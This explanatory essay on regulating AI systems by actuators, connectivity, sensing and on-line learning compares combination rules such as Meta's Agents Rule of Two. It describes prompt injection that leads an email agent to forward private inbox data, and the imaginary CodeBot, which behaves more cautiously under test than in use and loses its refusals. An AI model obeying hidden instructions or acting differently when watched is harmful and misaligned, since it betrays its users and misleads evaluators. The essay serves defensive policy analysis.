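# Restricting AI systems by what they can move, reach, sense and learn

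## The four limits, and the difference between fixed and learning software

Access restrictions on artificial intelligence (AI) are rules that limit what a computer system can do to the world or take in from it. Four properties recur in discussions of such rules. A system may have actuators, which are devices that turn a computer's output into physical movement or force, such as motors, valves and robot arms. It may have an external connection, which is any link that lets it send data to or receive data from computers outside its installation. It may take sensor input, which is data about the current state of the world from cameras, microphones, instruments or live feeds. It may also do on-line learning, which means changing its parameters (the numbers in a model that determine its behaviour) from experience while in use. "On-line" here refers to learning during use, not to the internet.

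No law or published proposal seems to combine exactly these four limits. Parts of the idea appear in AI legislation, engineering rules for machinery and policy essays. These sources differ on which property to restrict, and on whether one property is enough for a rule to apply to a system or several are needed.

### What a system loses with each property

Without a motor, pump and valve, a washing machine's control chip could still run through the whole programme, but no clothes would get clean. Similarly, an AI system without actuators produces text, pictures, numbers or signals, and a person or another machine has to act on them. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "embodiment gain" for connecting a model to physical actuators and sensors. It argues that the model's capabilities then shift from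 informational to physical, and that its faults may shift with them. The kind of error that misleads a reader when a chatbot makes it can injure someone when the model steers a robot arm.

Isolation keeps an AI system from reaching networks or devices outside a set boundary. It removes web search, messages, remote tools and commands to machines elsewhere. The system keeps everything it acquired in training, and people can still carry files in and out. Similarly, a shop's card terminal can read a card when the network is down, but it cannot check with the bank that the account holds any money. Agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps, lose the most under isolation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes Manus among its examples of agents, and Manus can search the web, develop software and make purchases online.

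A thermostat without its thermometer could follow a timetable, but it would heat a warm room as readily as a cold one. Without sensor input, an AI system works from its training data and whatever people type or load into it. It might plan a good route through a warehouse from the floor plan but have no information about the pallet that fell into the aisle this morning. It would also have no direct evidence of whether its last action worked.

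Some mail programs adjust their junk filter each time the owner marks a message as junk. If this adjustment is switched off, the filter still works as well as it did the day before, but it will keep letting a new kind of spam through however often the owner marks it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives a similar example of an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. CodeBot was trained in January, so its training doesn't cover software libraries released in March, and it repeats a mistake on a team's code even after a hundred corrections. This loss is slower than those from the other limits, because the system falls behind only as the world changes.

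### Train, freeze, deploy

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages by which large language models, the models behind chatbots, reach the public. Developers first collect and clean the data. They then "pre-train" a model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with further examples and with rewards for good outputs, then build it into a system. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Actuators, connections and sensors are all parts of the system, so two products can use the same model even if one has all of these parts and the other has none. Tests of the model alone will not show this difference.

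Before the final tests, developers stop changing the model's parameters, and the model is then called frozen. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing makes the evaluation valuable because users get the same model that the testers examined. When a frozen model goes out of date, developers gather feedback, train a new version, test it and swap it in. Between replacements, the model does not learn from the people who use it.

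With on-line learning, a system keeps training while it is in use. When a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion from a CodeBot that learns this way, its parameters change, so the assistant people use in month six differs from the one the testers approved. Large language models mostly do not work this way, which Goemans and colleagues attribute to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model that learns new tasks gets worse at its old ones. According to the Oxford essay, continual learning at scale is still some way off for the most advanced models.

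Some systems fall between fixed and learning software. The software company Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, on its users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from use of the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the parameters, tests the new version and releases it if the results are good. Each version is frozen while it serves users, but the product as a whole learns from them several times a day. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, 2026) describes an agent whose parameters stay fixed but whose success rate still rises with experience, because it has an external memory of written rules drawn from past episodes. People disagree about whether a rule on learning should cover either design.

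### Two kinds of fixed software

Fixed software does not rewrite its own rules or parameters while in use. It includes ordinary programs, whose rules people wrote, and frozen models, whose parameters came from training. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding guide to the European Union's AI Act, give standard spreadsheets as an example of ordinary programs, along with a database query that finds every customer who bought a certain product last month. A programmer can find the line of an ordinary program that computes a total, but nobody can work out a chatbot's next answer by reading its parameters, so developers learn what a frozen model does mostly by trying it.

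"Fixed" means that the software's procedure stays constant, though its output can vary. A frozen model's answer changes with the question and with any document the user uploads. Many chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different replies, but the odds of each reply stay the same. With on-line learning, the procedure itself changes, so the same input can produce a different result because of what the system has processed in between.

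The AI Act draws its main line between the two kinds of fixed software. Its definition covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and the European Commission reads "may" to mean that learning in use is optional. A spam filter is therefore an AI system under the Act whether it is frozen or still learning, while a standard spreadsheet is not. A rule about on-line learning would instead group the frozen filter with the spreadsheet. People who propose to leave "ordinary software" alone can have either line in mind, and the choice affects nearly every chatbot now in use, since these are AI systems under the Act but would fall outside a rule about on-line learning.

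### The loop of sensing, acting and learning

A machine with sensors and actuators can act and then sense the result. If it also learns in use, the result changes how it acts next time. Robotics researchers now build this loop on purpose. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran it on 16 two-armed robots that restocked groceries, made cocktails and brewed tea. All the robots shared one policy, the model that turns observations into movements. A central learner collected data from their successes, failures and occasional human interventions, used it to update the policy, and sent the new version back to the robots. Their average success rate across eight tasks reached 95%. In the more usual cycle, engineers collect data, train the policy and then deploy it, so a robot cannot benefit from what it encounters in use until the next round.

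The fleet in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) had up to 96 robots, and its design makes the part played by each property easy to follow:

1. Cameras and joint sensors record the scene and the robot's posture.
2. The observation goes over a network link to cloud servers, which compute a short sequence of movements and return it.
3. The robot carries out the movements.
4. A human operator marks the whole attempt as a success or a failure and resets the scene.
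5. The record goes to the servers. The learning algorithm imitates actions from successful attempts only, and uses the moments before each failure to choose which successes to practise most.
6. The updated policy returns to the fleet.

On a phone-packaging task, two robots that had supplied none of the training data improved their success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%. So what some robots learned carried over to others through the shared policy.

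Each of the four limits would affect this fleet differently. Without cameras, the policy would have no view of the scene, and without arms, there would be no attempts to label. Cutting the network link would stop the learning and also the arms, because the servers compute the arms' movements. A robot with its computing on board could carry on. Only a ban on on-line learning would leave the fleet working, at whatever skill it had reached. The learning also depends on the operators, because the algorithm could not sort successes from failures without their labels.

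Software without a body can also run a loop of this kind. *TAGR* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an advertising system for live-streamed shopping at the video company Kuaishou. The system takes in what the streamer is currently selling and what each viewer enters, likes, puts in a cart or orders. It then selects advertisements, and the viewers' reactions feed later updates of the model. Revenue rose 16.1% against the system it replaced, but that figure covers the whole redesign and does not isolate the effect of learning in use. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) describes a similar system, whose learner trains continually on small batches of fresh data and sends new parameters to the computers that serve the advertisements in real time.

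### Six systems compared

The table marks the four properties for six kinds of system. "Doubtful" means that the answer depends on how a rule words the property.

| System | Actuators | External connection | Sensor input | On-line learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet on one office computer | No | No | No | No |
| Frozen chatbot on a company's servers | No | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Frozen coding agent with internet access | No | Yes | Doubtful | No |
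| Warehouse robot with a frozen vision model | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| Recommendation or fraud-detection system that updates from live data | No | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Networked robot that learns on the job | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of the doubt is about sensor input. Clicks and card payments are live data about what people are doing, and in the advertising loop they carry the result of the last action back to the system, as the cameras and the operator's label do for the robots. That is a good reason to count them. But no instrument is measuring anything physical, and if a click counts then presumably so does every form on every website, which would make the property too common to be of much use in a rule. A recommendation system has three of the four properties if clicks count and two if they do not, so this choice alone would decide whether a rule with a threshold of three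 covers it. The same question arises when a user uploads a photograph to a chatbot or a coding agent reads a live web page.

Whether the warehouse robot has an external connection depends on where its "own installation" ends. If the computer that sends it orders is in the same building and belongs to the same operator, the whole warehouse could count as a single installation with no outside link. The spreadsheet's row applies only to a plain spreadsheet, because one that pulls in share prices has an external connection and a live feed. The coding agent's "No" under actuators is also open to question, because it has no motor of its own but, with internet access, may be able to send commands to somebody else's.

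### The problem for a rule-maker

A rule broad enough to catch every dangerous system also catches software the economy runs on. Card payments, email and airline booking all use external connections. A rule triggered by any actuator would cover lifts and factory lines, and one triggered by any sensor would cover thermostats and heart monitors. On-line learning is a much narrower trigger, but it covers the fraud-detection system in the table and misses the frozen coding agent, even though such an agent can be dangerous. Goemans and colleagues cite Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that joined a language model to tools such as a code browser and a debugger, as the first agent built on a language model to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. They also cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex system around the coding agent Claude Code in the autumn of 2025. Such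 work doesn't require actuators or a model that learns in use.

The AI Act handles the same problem by sorting systems first by technique and then by use. The European Commission places spreadsheets, simple averages and chess programs that apply hand-written rules outside the definition of AI. It also excludes some tools that use machine learning, such as one that allocates bandwidth on a communications satellite, and it treats many years of established use as a sign that a system belongs with basic data processing. It expects the vast majority of the remaining systems to face no requirements under the Act, because the duties apply mainly to particular uses. A rule about access has no such filter unless its drafters add one. A rule covering any program with an external connection, whether or not the program learns, would apply to the bank's payment server as much as to the coding agent, and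 would cost far more than a rule limited to learning systems.

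## The case for restricting combinations and leaving each property free

A combination rule applies only when a system has several listed properties at once. Supporters accept that sensing, moving, connecting and learning are each ordinary, but argue that many serious harms require two or three of them together. For a robot to pick up a dangerous habit at work and hurt someone, it needs sensors to supply the experience, learning to turn the experience into a habit, and motors to act on it. Removing any one of these prevents that kind of accident, so a government could forbid the combination and leave each property legal outside it.

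A combination rule also lets designers give up whichever property they value least. A hospital may need a robot's cameras and arms but not its learning, while a research group that trains robots in simulation needs the learning but not real arms. A ban on learning would close the research group down but hardly affect the hospital.

Security engineers also favor restricting combinations because they do not know how to make a language model reliably ignore hostile instructions hidden in the material it reads. They therefore try to limit the damage a model can do if it follows those instructions. This works even if the model behaves badly, but it assumes that the harm requires several properties together and that the rule names the right ones.

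### What each rule covers

Four yes/no properties give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 kinds of system. One kind has none of the properties, four have one, six have two, four have three, and one has all four. These counts can be used to work out how many kinds of system each rule restricts.

| Rule applies to systems with | Kinds covered, out of 16 | Working |
|---|---|---|
| Any property | 15 | All except the kind with none |
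| Two or more | 11 | 6 + 4 + 1 |
| Learning plus any other | 7 | 8 kinds learn, less the one that does nothing else |
| Three or more | 5 | 4 + 1 |
| All four | 1 | 1 |

Some kinds contain far more products than others. Software that has a network connection but does not learn and has no sensors or actuators is a single kind, and it includes much of what offices run. Systems that learn but have no sensor, actuator or connection are also a single kind, but they must be rare. The count of kinds therefore measures how many designs a rule leaves open, but is a poor guide to how many products would fall under the rule.

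The rules give these results for the six example systems. "Doubtful" again means the answer depends on the rule's wording of a property.

| System | Properties | All four | Three or more | Two or more | Learning plus any other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet on one office computer | 0 | No | No | No | No |
| Frozen chatbot on a company's servers | 1 or 2 | No | No | Doubtful | No |
| Frozen coding agent with internet access | 1 or 2 | No | No | Doubtful | No |
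| Warehouse robot with a frozen vision model | 2 or 3 | No | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| Recommendation or fraud-detection system that updates from live data | 2 or 3 | No | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Networked robot that learns on the job | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The coding agent is a difficult case because it has two of the properties only if live web pages count as sensor input. A threshold of two might cover it, but would also cover a household thermostat, which reads a thermometer and works a valve. A rule that broad loses most of its advantage over a rule about single properties. A rule on "learning plus any other property" exempts the thermostat and all other fixed software, but it is very close to a plain rule on learning, because the only learning systems it exempts are those with no sensor, actuator or outside link.

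### When removing one property is enough

A harm can usually come about by more than one route, and each route needs its own set of properties. Removing a property prevents the harm only if every route needs that property.

Suppose a waterworks runs a system that measures chlorine, learns from its readings, works the dosing pump, and accepts commands for the pump over a network. The harm to prevent is an overdose, and the engineers can think of two routes:

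- **A bad habit.** Over a hot summer the system learns to dose heavily, and it goes on doing so when the weather cools. This needs sensor input, learning and an actuator.
- **A break-in.** An outsider sends a command over the network and the pump runs. This needs an external connection and an actuator.

Both routes depend on the system's connection to the pump, so the engineers can block both by disconnecting the system and setting the dose by hand. Switching off the learning would prevent only the bad habit, and cutting the network would prevent only the break-in.

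Now suppose that the engineer who sets the pump by hand copies the figure on the system's screen. The bad habit can cause an overdose again, even though the system has no actuator, because the engineer sets the pump to the wrong figure. Removing one property is no longer enough. The waterworks has to remove sensor input or learning to prevent the wrong figure, and the connection or the actuator to prevent the break-in.

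This example also shows that a rule that counts properties works less well than one that names the dangerous pairs. Those pairs are sensor input with learning, and connection with actuator. A rule that lists them restricts 7 of the 16 kinds of system. A rule against "two or more" properties also covers both pairs, but it restricts 11 kinds. A "three or more" rule restricts only 5 and misses a system that has one dangerous pair and no other property. Banning learning and external connections outright would also prevent both pairs, but it would restrict 12 kinds.

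A rule that counts properties also lets the designer give up whichever one is easiest to do without. If the rule covers only systems with all four, the waterworks could comply by switching off the learning, and the break-in would be just as easy. A list of dangerous combinations avoids this problem. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a security design for groups of AI agents, uses such a list to bar certain pairs of actions from occurring in the same session. But whoever writes the list has to think of every route in advance, and the waterworks' engineers missed the one that ran through their own colleague.

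### The Agents Rule of Two

Software security already uses rules that restrict combinations. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) notes in *Chromium Docs* that Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, has had one since 2019. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* allows programmers to combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege, meaning broad power over the rest of the computer. A browser can hardly avoid untrustworthy inputs, since almost everything it handles comes from the internet, so in practice programmers either use a language that prevents the common memory errors or run the code where it can do little damage. In an older copy of the document, *Rule of 2*, the Chrome Security Team warns that it will generally not approve a feature that has all three.

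*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes a similar trio of properties: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker may have written, and a way to send information out. The danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. An agent with all three properties can read the hidden instructions, collect the user's data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the properties prevents this theft.

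Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on both ideas. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, it allows an agent no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally. Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, for example by deleting a file or making a booking.

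A new session begins when the agent restarts with a fresh context window, which is the text the model works from. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent is not allowed to work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the designer has to provide another reliable check.

Meta's main example is Email-Bot, an imaginary agent that reads, summarises and answers a user's mail. A spam message tells it to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them. The designer can let Email-Bot read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. Running it in a test environment with no real inbox removes B. To limit C, the designer can let it write only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft before it goes out. Meta works through three more imaginary agents:

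| Agent | Properties it keeps | What the designer does about the other one |
|---|---|---|
| Public travel assistant | A and B | The user confirms each booking or payment, and the agent opens only web addresses that trusted sources return |
| Web research assistant | A and C | The browser runs in a sandbox without saved logins, and the agent receives little private information |
| Internal coding agent | B and C | The company filters everything the agent reads by who wrote it, and people review wrongly blocked material |

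An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. It might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens any internal system. This is acceptable because the attack requires hostile input, then sensitive access, then an outward action, and the switch prevents the last step.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule, whose "change state" property covers damage beyond the data theft that his own trifecta addressed. He also discussed *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tried to break 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). Their attacks adapted to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near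 zero. This is good evidence for limiting what a fooled agent can do instead of relying on a filter to keep it from being fooled. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for securing agents that run on computer clusters, still treats the same three-way combination as typically necessary for serious harm.

Willison's one objection was to Meta's diagram, which showed the properties as three overlapping circles and marked the overlap of untrustworthy inputs and changing state as "safe". He pointed out that an agent with these two properties can do harm without access to private data or sensitive systems. For example, a hostile web page might get it to post abuse on a public forum. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can write and communicate freely only where nothing important to its user's security is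 at stake, such as in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label on the overlaps from "safe" to "lower risk".

The new label is more accurate, and Ayzenberg's reply saves the rule by broadening what B covers. If every system worth protecting counts as sensitive, a harmful agent will always have all three properties. But the designer has to decide in advance which systems matter, and would probably leave out the public forum because the people harmed there are not the agent's users. Meta treats the rule as a supplement to ordinary security practice. It does not claim that the rule prevents an agent's own mistakes, and it warns that a user may approve a request without reading it. It also expects trouble with agents that work in the background, where stopping to ask a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

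These three properties sort systems differently from the four limits. Whether input is untrustworthy depends on who could have written or altered it, so a camera in a locked room may supply trustworthy sensor input, and an old email is untrustworthy even though it isn't sensor input. None of the four limits corresponds to access to private data. Property C covers actuators and external connections, but also deleting a file on the same computer, which requires neither. The frozen coding agent has only one or two of the four properties, but it has all three of Meta's if it reads public web pages, holds the company's passwords and can publish code.

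Meta's list omits learning, or at least leaves unclear whether it is covered. *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a post of the same name on the security weblog mbgsec, asks whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state. It guesses not, but says that internal state would become crucial for agents that keep permanent notes. The session limit works because a new session starts without whatever the agent read in the old one. An agent with a lasting memory, such as the one Tablan describes, could store a hostile instruction in one session and follow it in a later session that satisfies the rule. A model that learns in use could do the same, and nobody could find the instruction by reading its parameters.

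### Aguirre's autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, applies a combination rule to capabilities. Aguirre, a physics professor, wants governments to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to mean a system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He argues that the most acute risks lie where the three meet. His definitions come with examples:

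- **Strong autonomy:** the system can carry out many-step tasks or complex actions in the real world without significant human oversight, or someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving vehicles and financial trading bots have it, and the language model GPT-4 does not.
- **Strong generality:** it has a wide scope, can do tasks that nobody trained it for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 has it. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not.
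- **Strong intelligence:** it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold has it, and GPT-4 does not.

Requirements increase with the number of strong properties a system has. Several of these requirements involve a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

| Risk tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
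|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level, plus independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk and meets further specifications, including a kill switch that nobody can remove |
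| RT-4 | Above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training, or 10²⁰ per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

Three yes/no properties give eight kinds of system, with one in RT-0, three in RT-1, three in RT-2 and one in RT-3. GPT-4 and AlphaFold are both in RT-1, for different reasons. RT-4 depends on computing power rather than a combination of properties. Aguirre includes it as a hard backstop because regulators can measure computation more easily than capability.

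Aguirre's *How to not build AGI* also proposes strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, so a victim would not have to prove that anyone was careless. Liability would also be joint and several, which lets the victim recover the whole sum from any one of the responsible parties. Developers could have the ordinary, fault-based rules apply instead by showing that one property is missing or manageable. Those rules would cover a narrow system such as a self-driving car, a capable and general system that can barely act by itself, or a general and autonomous assistant of limited ability. Aguirre expects the difference in liability to push companies towards these designs before detailed regulation is ready.

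The scheme in *Keep the Future Human* is more gradual than the Rule of Two, with duties that may begin at one property. Its *Engineering the future* chapter describes systems with two of the properties as more widely useful but riskier, and likely to need major efforts to manage. The scheme only roughly leaves each property free, because a company can build a system that is strong in a single property without approval but may need approval to release it.

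Autonomy, generality and intelligence differ from the four limits mainly in how they are checked. An inspector can see whether a robot has a network cable, but someone has to test a model to find out how autonomous or intelligent it is, and generality can't be removed by disconnecting a part. Autonomy overlaps with having actuators, since Aguirre's examples include vehicles and robots, but a trading bot is autonomous without moving anything. Generality includes learning new tasks, though a frozen model can qualify as general, as GPT-4 did. Intelligence has no counterpart among the four limits. A frozen coding agent that works for hours without supervision, across many fields and at expert level, would fall in RT-3 but would escape a rule that covers only systems with three of the four access properties.

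Capabilities are also harder to remove permanently. A developer can release a general, expert-level model without any agent software and describe it as passive, and a customer can add the software the next day. Aguirre's definitions cover this case by counting a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so, and by exempting passive systems only if they stay passive even under modest modification. Many capable general models would be hard to classify as passive under that test.

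### The European Parliament's smart robots

The closest published list to the four limits comes from the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution that asked the European Commission to propose common definitions for smart robots. Its first paragraph gives five characteristics for the Commission to consider:

1. The robot acquires autonomy through sensors, by exchanging data with its environment, or both, and it trades and analyses those data.
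2. It learns from experience and interaction. The resolution marks this criterion as optional.
3. It has at least a minor physical support.
4. It adapts its behaviour and actions to the environment.
5. It is not alive in the biological sense.

An annex repeats the list with small changes. It drops the point about life, refers to "the form of the robot's physical support", and includes learning without calling it optional. Both versions only list things to consider, but the difference would matter if a legislator turned them into a strict test. If a physical support counts as an actuator and adaptation is left aside, a system would need an actuator plus either sensors or a connection. That covers 6 of the 16 kinds if learning is optional, and 3 if learning is also required. The frozen warehouse robot would count as a smart robot only on the first reading, and the recommendation system would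 not count on either because it has no body.

The Parliament's criteria only partly match the four limits. Its "physical support" criterion is broader than "actuator", since a smart speaker has a physical support but no arm or wheel. The Parliament also lists sensors and data exchange as alternatives, while the four limits treat them separately. Adaptation is different from learning, since a robot with learning turned off can still adapt its behaviour by steering round a fallen box.

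The Parliament wanted a register of advanced robots, compulsory insurance, and a compensation fund for damage that no policy covered, rather than a ban on these machines. In its resolution, it also called for interoperability between networked robots, on the ground that real-time data flows would make them more flexible and autonomous. This encouraged one of the properties that an access rule would restrict. The Commission could refuse the recommendations but had to give reasons, according to EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence MEPs call for EU wide liability rules* (2017).

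Learning mattered to the European Parliament mainly because it makes blame hard to assign. Under the product liability law of the time, an injured person had to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. In its resolution, Parliament doubted that this law would be enough for robots that learn from their own varied experience and so behave in ways nobody could foresee. It proposed that a trainer's responsibility should increase with the robot's ability to learn and the length of its training. It also distinguished skills taught by a trainer from skills the robot learned by itself, which resembles the distinction between frozen and learning systems. EU machinery law has since addressed self-evolving behaviour, as the next section describes.

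### Splitting a system to stay under the threshold

A rule that limits how many properties a system can have must define what counts as one system, because a designer can divide a system into parts that each stay under the limit. For example, one agent might read the open web and write summaries for a second agent, which reads only those summaries but holds the company's passwords and can publish code. Each appears to have two of Meta's three properties. But a summary can contain a hostile instruction from the web, so the designer has to treat it as untrustworthy input, which gives the second agent all three properties.

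*Keep the Future Human* favours composite systems in which no component comes close to AGI and only the whole is both highly general and highly capable, provided that people can monitor how the parts work together. Without that monitoring, the same design could be a way to evade restrictions rather than a safeguard.

The obvious way to split a system that has all four properties is to separate learning from acting, as in the robot fleet that Wang and colleagues ran with a central learner. Counted separately, the robots have sensors, actuators and a connection but do not learn, and the central learner has no actuators. An "all four" rule would cover neither, although the fleet as a whole senses, acts, communicates and learns. To close this gap, the rule would have to treat machines that pass parameters to one another as a single system. It would also have to define how often they can do so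 before ordinary software updates count as learning in use.

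## The case for restricting learning in use first

A regulator who approves a machine assumes that the machine in use will stay the same as the one that passed the tests. Testers can examine a robot with its arms, cameras and network link in place, and their results will still describe its software a year later unless it learns in use, in which case they may be out of date within a month. This is the main argument for restricting learning before the other properties, since most other safeguards depend on knowing how the system behaves.

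### How an evaluation expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative works through the problem with CodeBot, its imaginary coding assistant that learns from users' reactions. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malicious software, gives only limited help with known security weaknesses, and writes secure code by default. It passes. The essay then describes three ways in which six months of ordinary use could make those findings wrong:

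- Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons. It learns from them and becomes better at exploiting vulnerabilities than it was when the evaluators tested it.
- Users who meet a refusal object that they need the answer for their work, and usually they are telling the truth. If the updates reward satisfied users, CodeBot refuses less and less.
- CodeBot picks up the signs of a test, such as formal questions and systematic probing, and behaves more cautiously under test than in normal use.

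All of this can happen without anyone attacking CodeBot. Losing refusals is probably the most worrying case, because the feedback cannot correct it. A criminal who receives working malicious code is as satisfied as a security professional, so both give the same feedback, and the victim never rates the answer.

CodeBot's safety training is also stored in the same parameters as its skills, and nothing protects one from changes to the other. Learning that overwrites an old skill can therefore overwrite a refusal too. Developers have no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the parameters afterwards, but they can delete a harmful document from a system that looks up information in documents.

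The scenarios are imaginary, but studies of fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, provide related evidence. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which fine-tuning quickly eroded a model's safeguards, even when the users meant no harm. The scenario about detecting tests is a weaker argument against on-line learning, because a model could learn to detect tests in its original training and still do so when frozen.

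Repeating the tests is an imperfect remedy, because a system that learns from every interaction also learns from the tests and may learn to pass them without becoming safer. Evaluators could instead test a copy with learning switched off, but the result would describe the system only as it was when copied. The essay compares the value of an evaluation to something with a half-life, since each interaction can make the system a little more different from the one that was evaluated.

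The essay also suggests inspecting the model's internal mechanisms. If researchers knew which 50 features inside a model produced its refusals, they could check those features after every batch of updates and might find damage before the model's behaviour changed. This would be quicker than testing an almost endless supply of prompts. But current methods describe a fixed model, and methods for tracking a feature while the model learns are not yet mature.

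### Laws that assume a finished product

Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, describes legal problems with learning in use. Some duties in the EU's AI Act and in California's SB 53 apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Legislators use that amount as a rough measure of capability, but it becomes less reliable if a model can gain capabilities from use. Two customers could also start with the same model and end up with different ones, so there could be at least as many models to regulate as users.

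Audits have a similar weakness. An auditor might find that a model gives little help with biological weapons, but a year of use at a pharmaceutical company could then gradually make it more capable, even if the company doesn't intend or notice the change.

Learning in use also makes liability harder to assign. Wilf-Townsend, who teaches law at Georgetown University, imagines a developer who takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in a model. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent, through everyday use, unintentionally teaches the adapted version to discriminate against clients. The agent who caused the change had little chance of detecting it, and the developer, who has the expertise to detect it, no longer controls the model.

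The leading AI companies now have both the expertise and the control, which makes them the natural ones to regulate. Online learning would separate expertise from control. Some lawyers prefer to regulate how a company conducts itself during development rather than regulate particular models. Online learning would also weaken that approach, because important changes would happen after development had ended.

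Neither Wilf-Townsend nor the Oxford essay calls for a ban on learning. Wilf-Townsend thinks regulators may want to monitor models continuously, examine individual users' copies, or limit how developers allow models to change. He warns that monitoring individual copies could threaten users' privacy. Limiting learning would require less of that monitoring, which is a practical advantage. Wilf-Townsend also accepts that the problem may never arise, or that learning in use may be little more than a better memory.

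### Aviation guidance

Aviation regulators already have to decide how to treat software that can both learn and move an aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first released in August 2024, separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which continues to change.

For learned AI, the designer provides evidence of safety before the system enters service, then monitors it as part of the aircraft's normal safety programme. The designer can record data in flight and use them to train a better version, but each new version has to go through safety assurance, which limits how often the system can be updated. The designer must also consider from the start the full range of conditions the system will meet during its life.

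This approach cannot work for learning AI, because nobody can approve each version of a system that changes continuously. The designer would have to show that the learning process itself is safe. The FAA warns that such a system could become less safe than it was originally by learning something inaccurate, or something true only of the conditions it happened to meet. It suggests that new regulations may be necessary, perhaps with active monitoring or repeated certification, and treats learning systems as a research topic for now. The present methods in its roadmap do not cover on-line learning, but the roadmap does not ban it.

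Freezing a system before use does not make it easy to approve. Engineers normally trace each part of an aircraft's software back to a requirement, and they cannot do this for a neural network with thousands of parameters. The FAA says its existing software guidance is inadequate even for learned AI, which does not change after training. A rule against on-line learning would give inspectors a system that stays the same, but they would still need new ways to examine it.

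The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules for AI. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems (EASA, 2026). They cover models that learn from labelled or unlabelled examples, and Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA would later extend them to reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards for good results. Comments closed in March 2026 (EASA, 2026), and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes the proposal as still awaiting EASA's responses. A further proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

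In June 2026, EASA released a draft of broader technical guidance that does include reinforcement learning, along with operations with no human user present. Comments closed on 12 August. Including reinforcement learning does not settle whether a system may learn in flight, because an engineer can train a model with rewards and freeze it before takeoff. In its September paper, EASA tells authorities to find out how an applicant will detect falling performance and changes in the data after deployment. The paper does not ban on-line learning or set out a way to approve it.

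### Medical devices, machinery and the AI Act

Medical regulators have gone further towards allowing change. In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) contrasted "locked" algorithms with "adaptive" ones. A locked algorithm gives the same result for the same input every time and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. A frozen chatbot fits neither description well, because it does not learn but can give different answers to the same question.

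The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024. The manufacturer's plan has three parts:

1. A description of the changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks.

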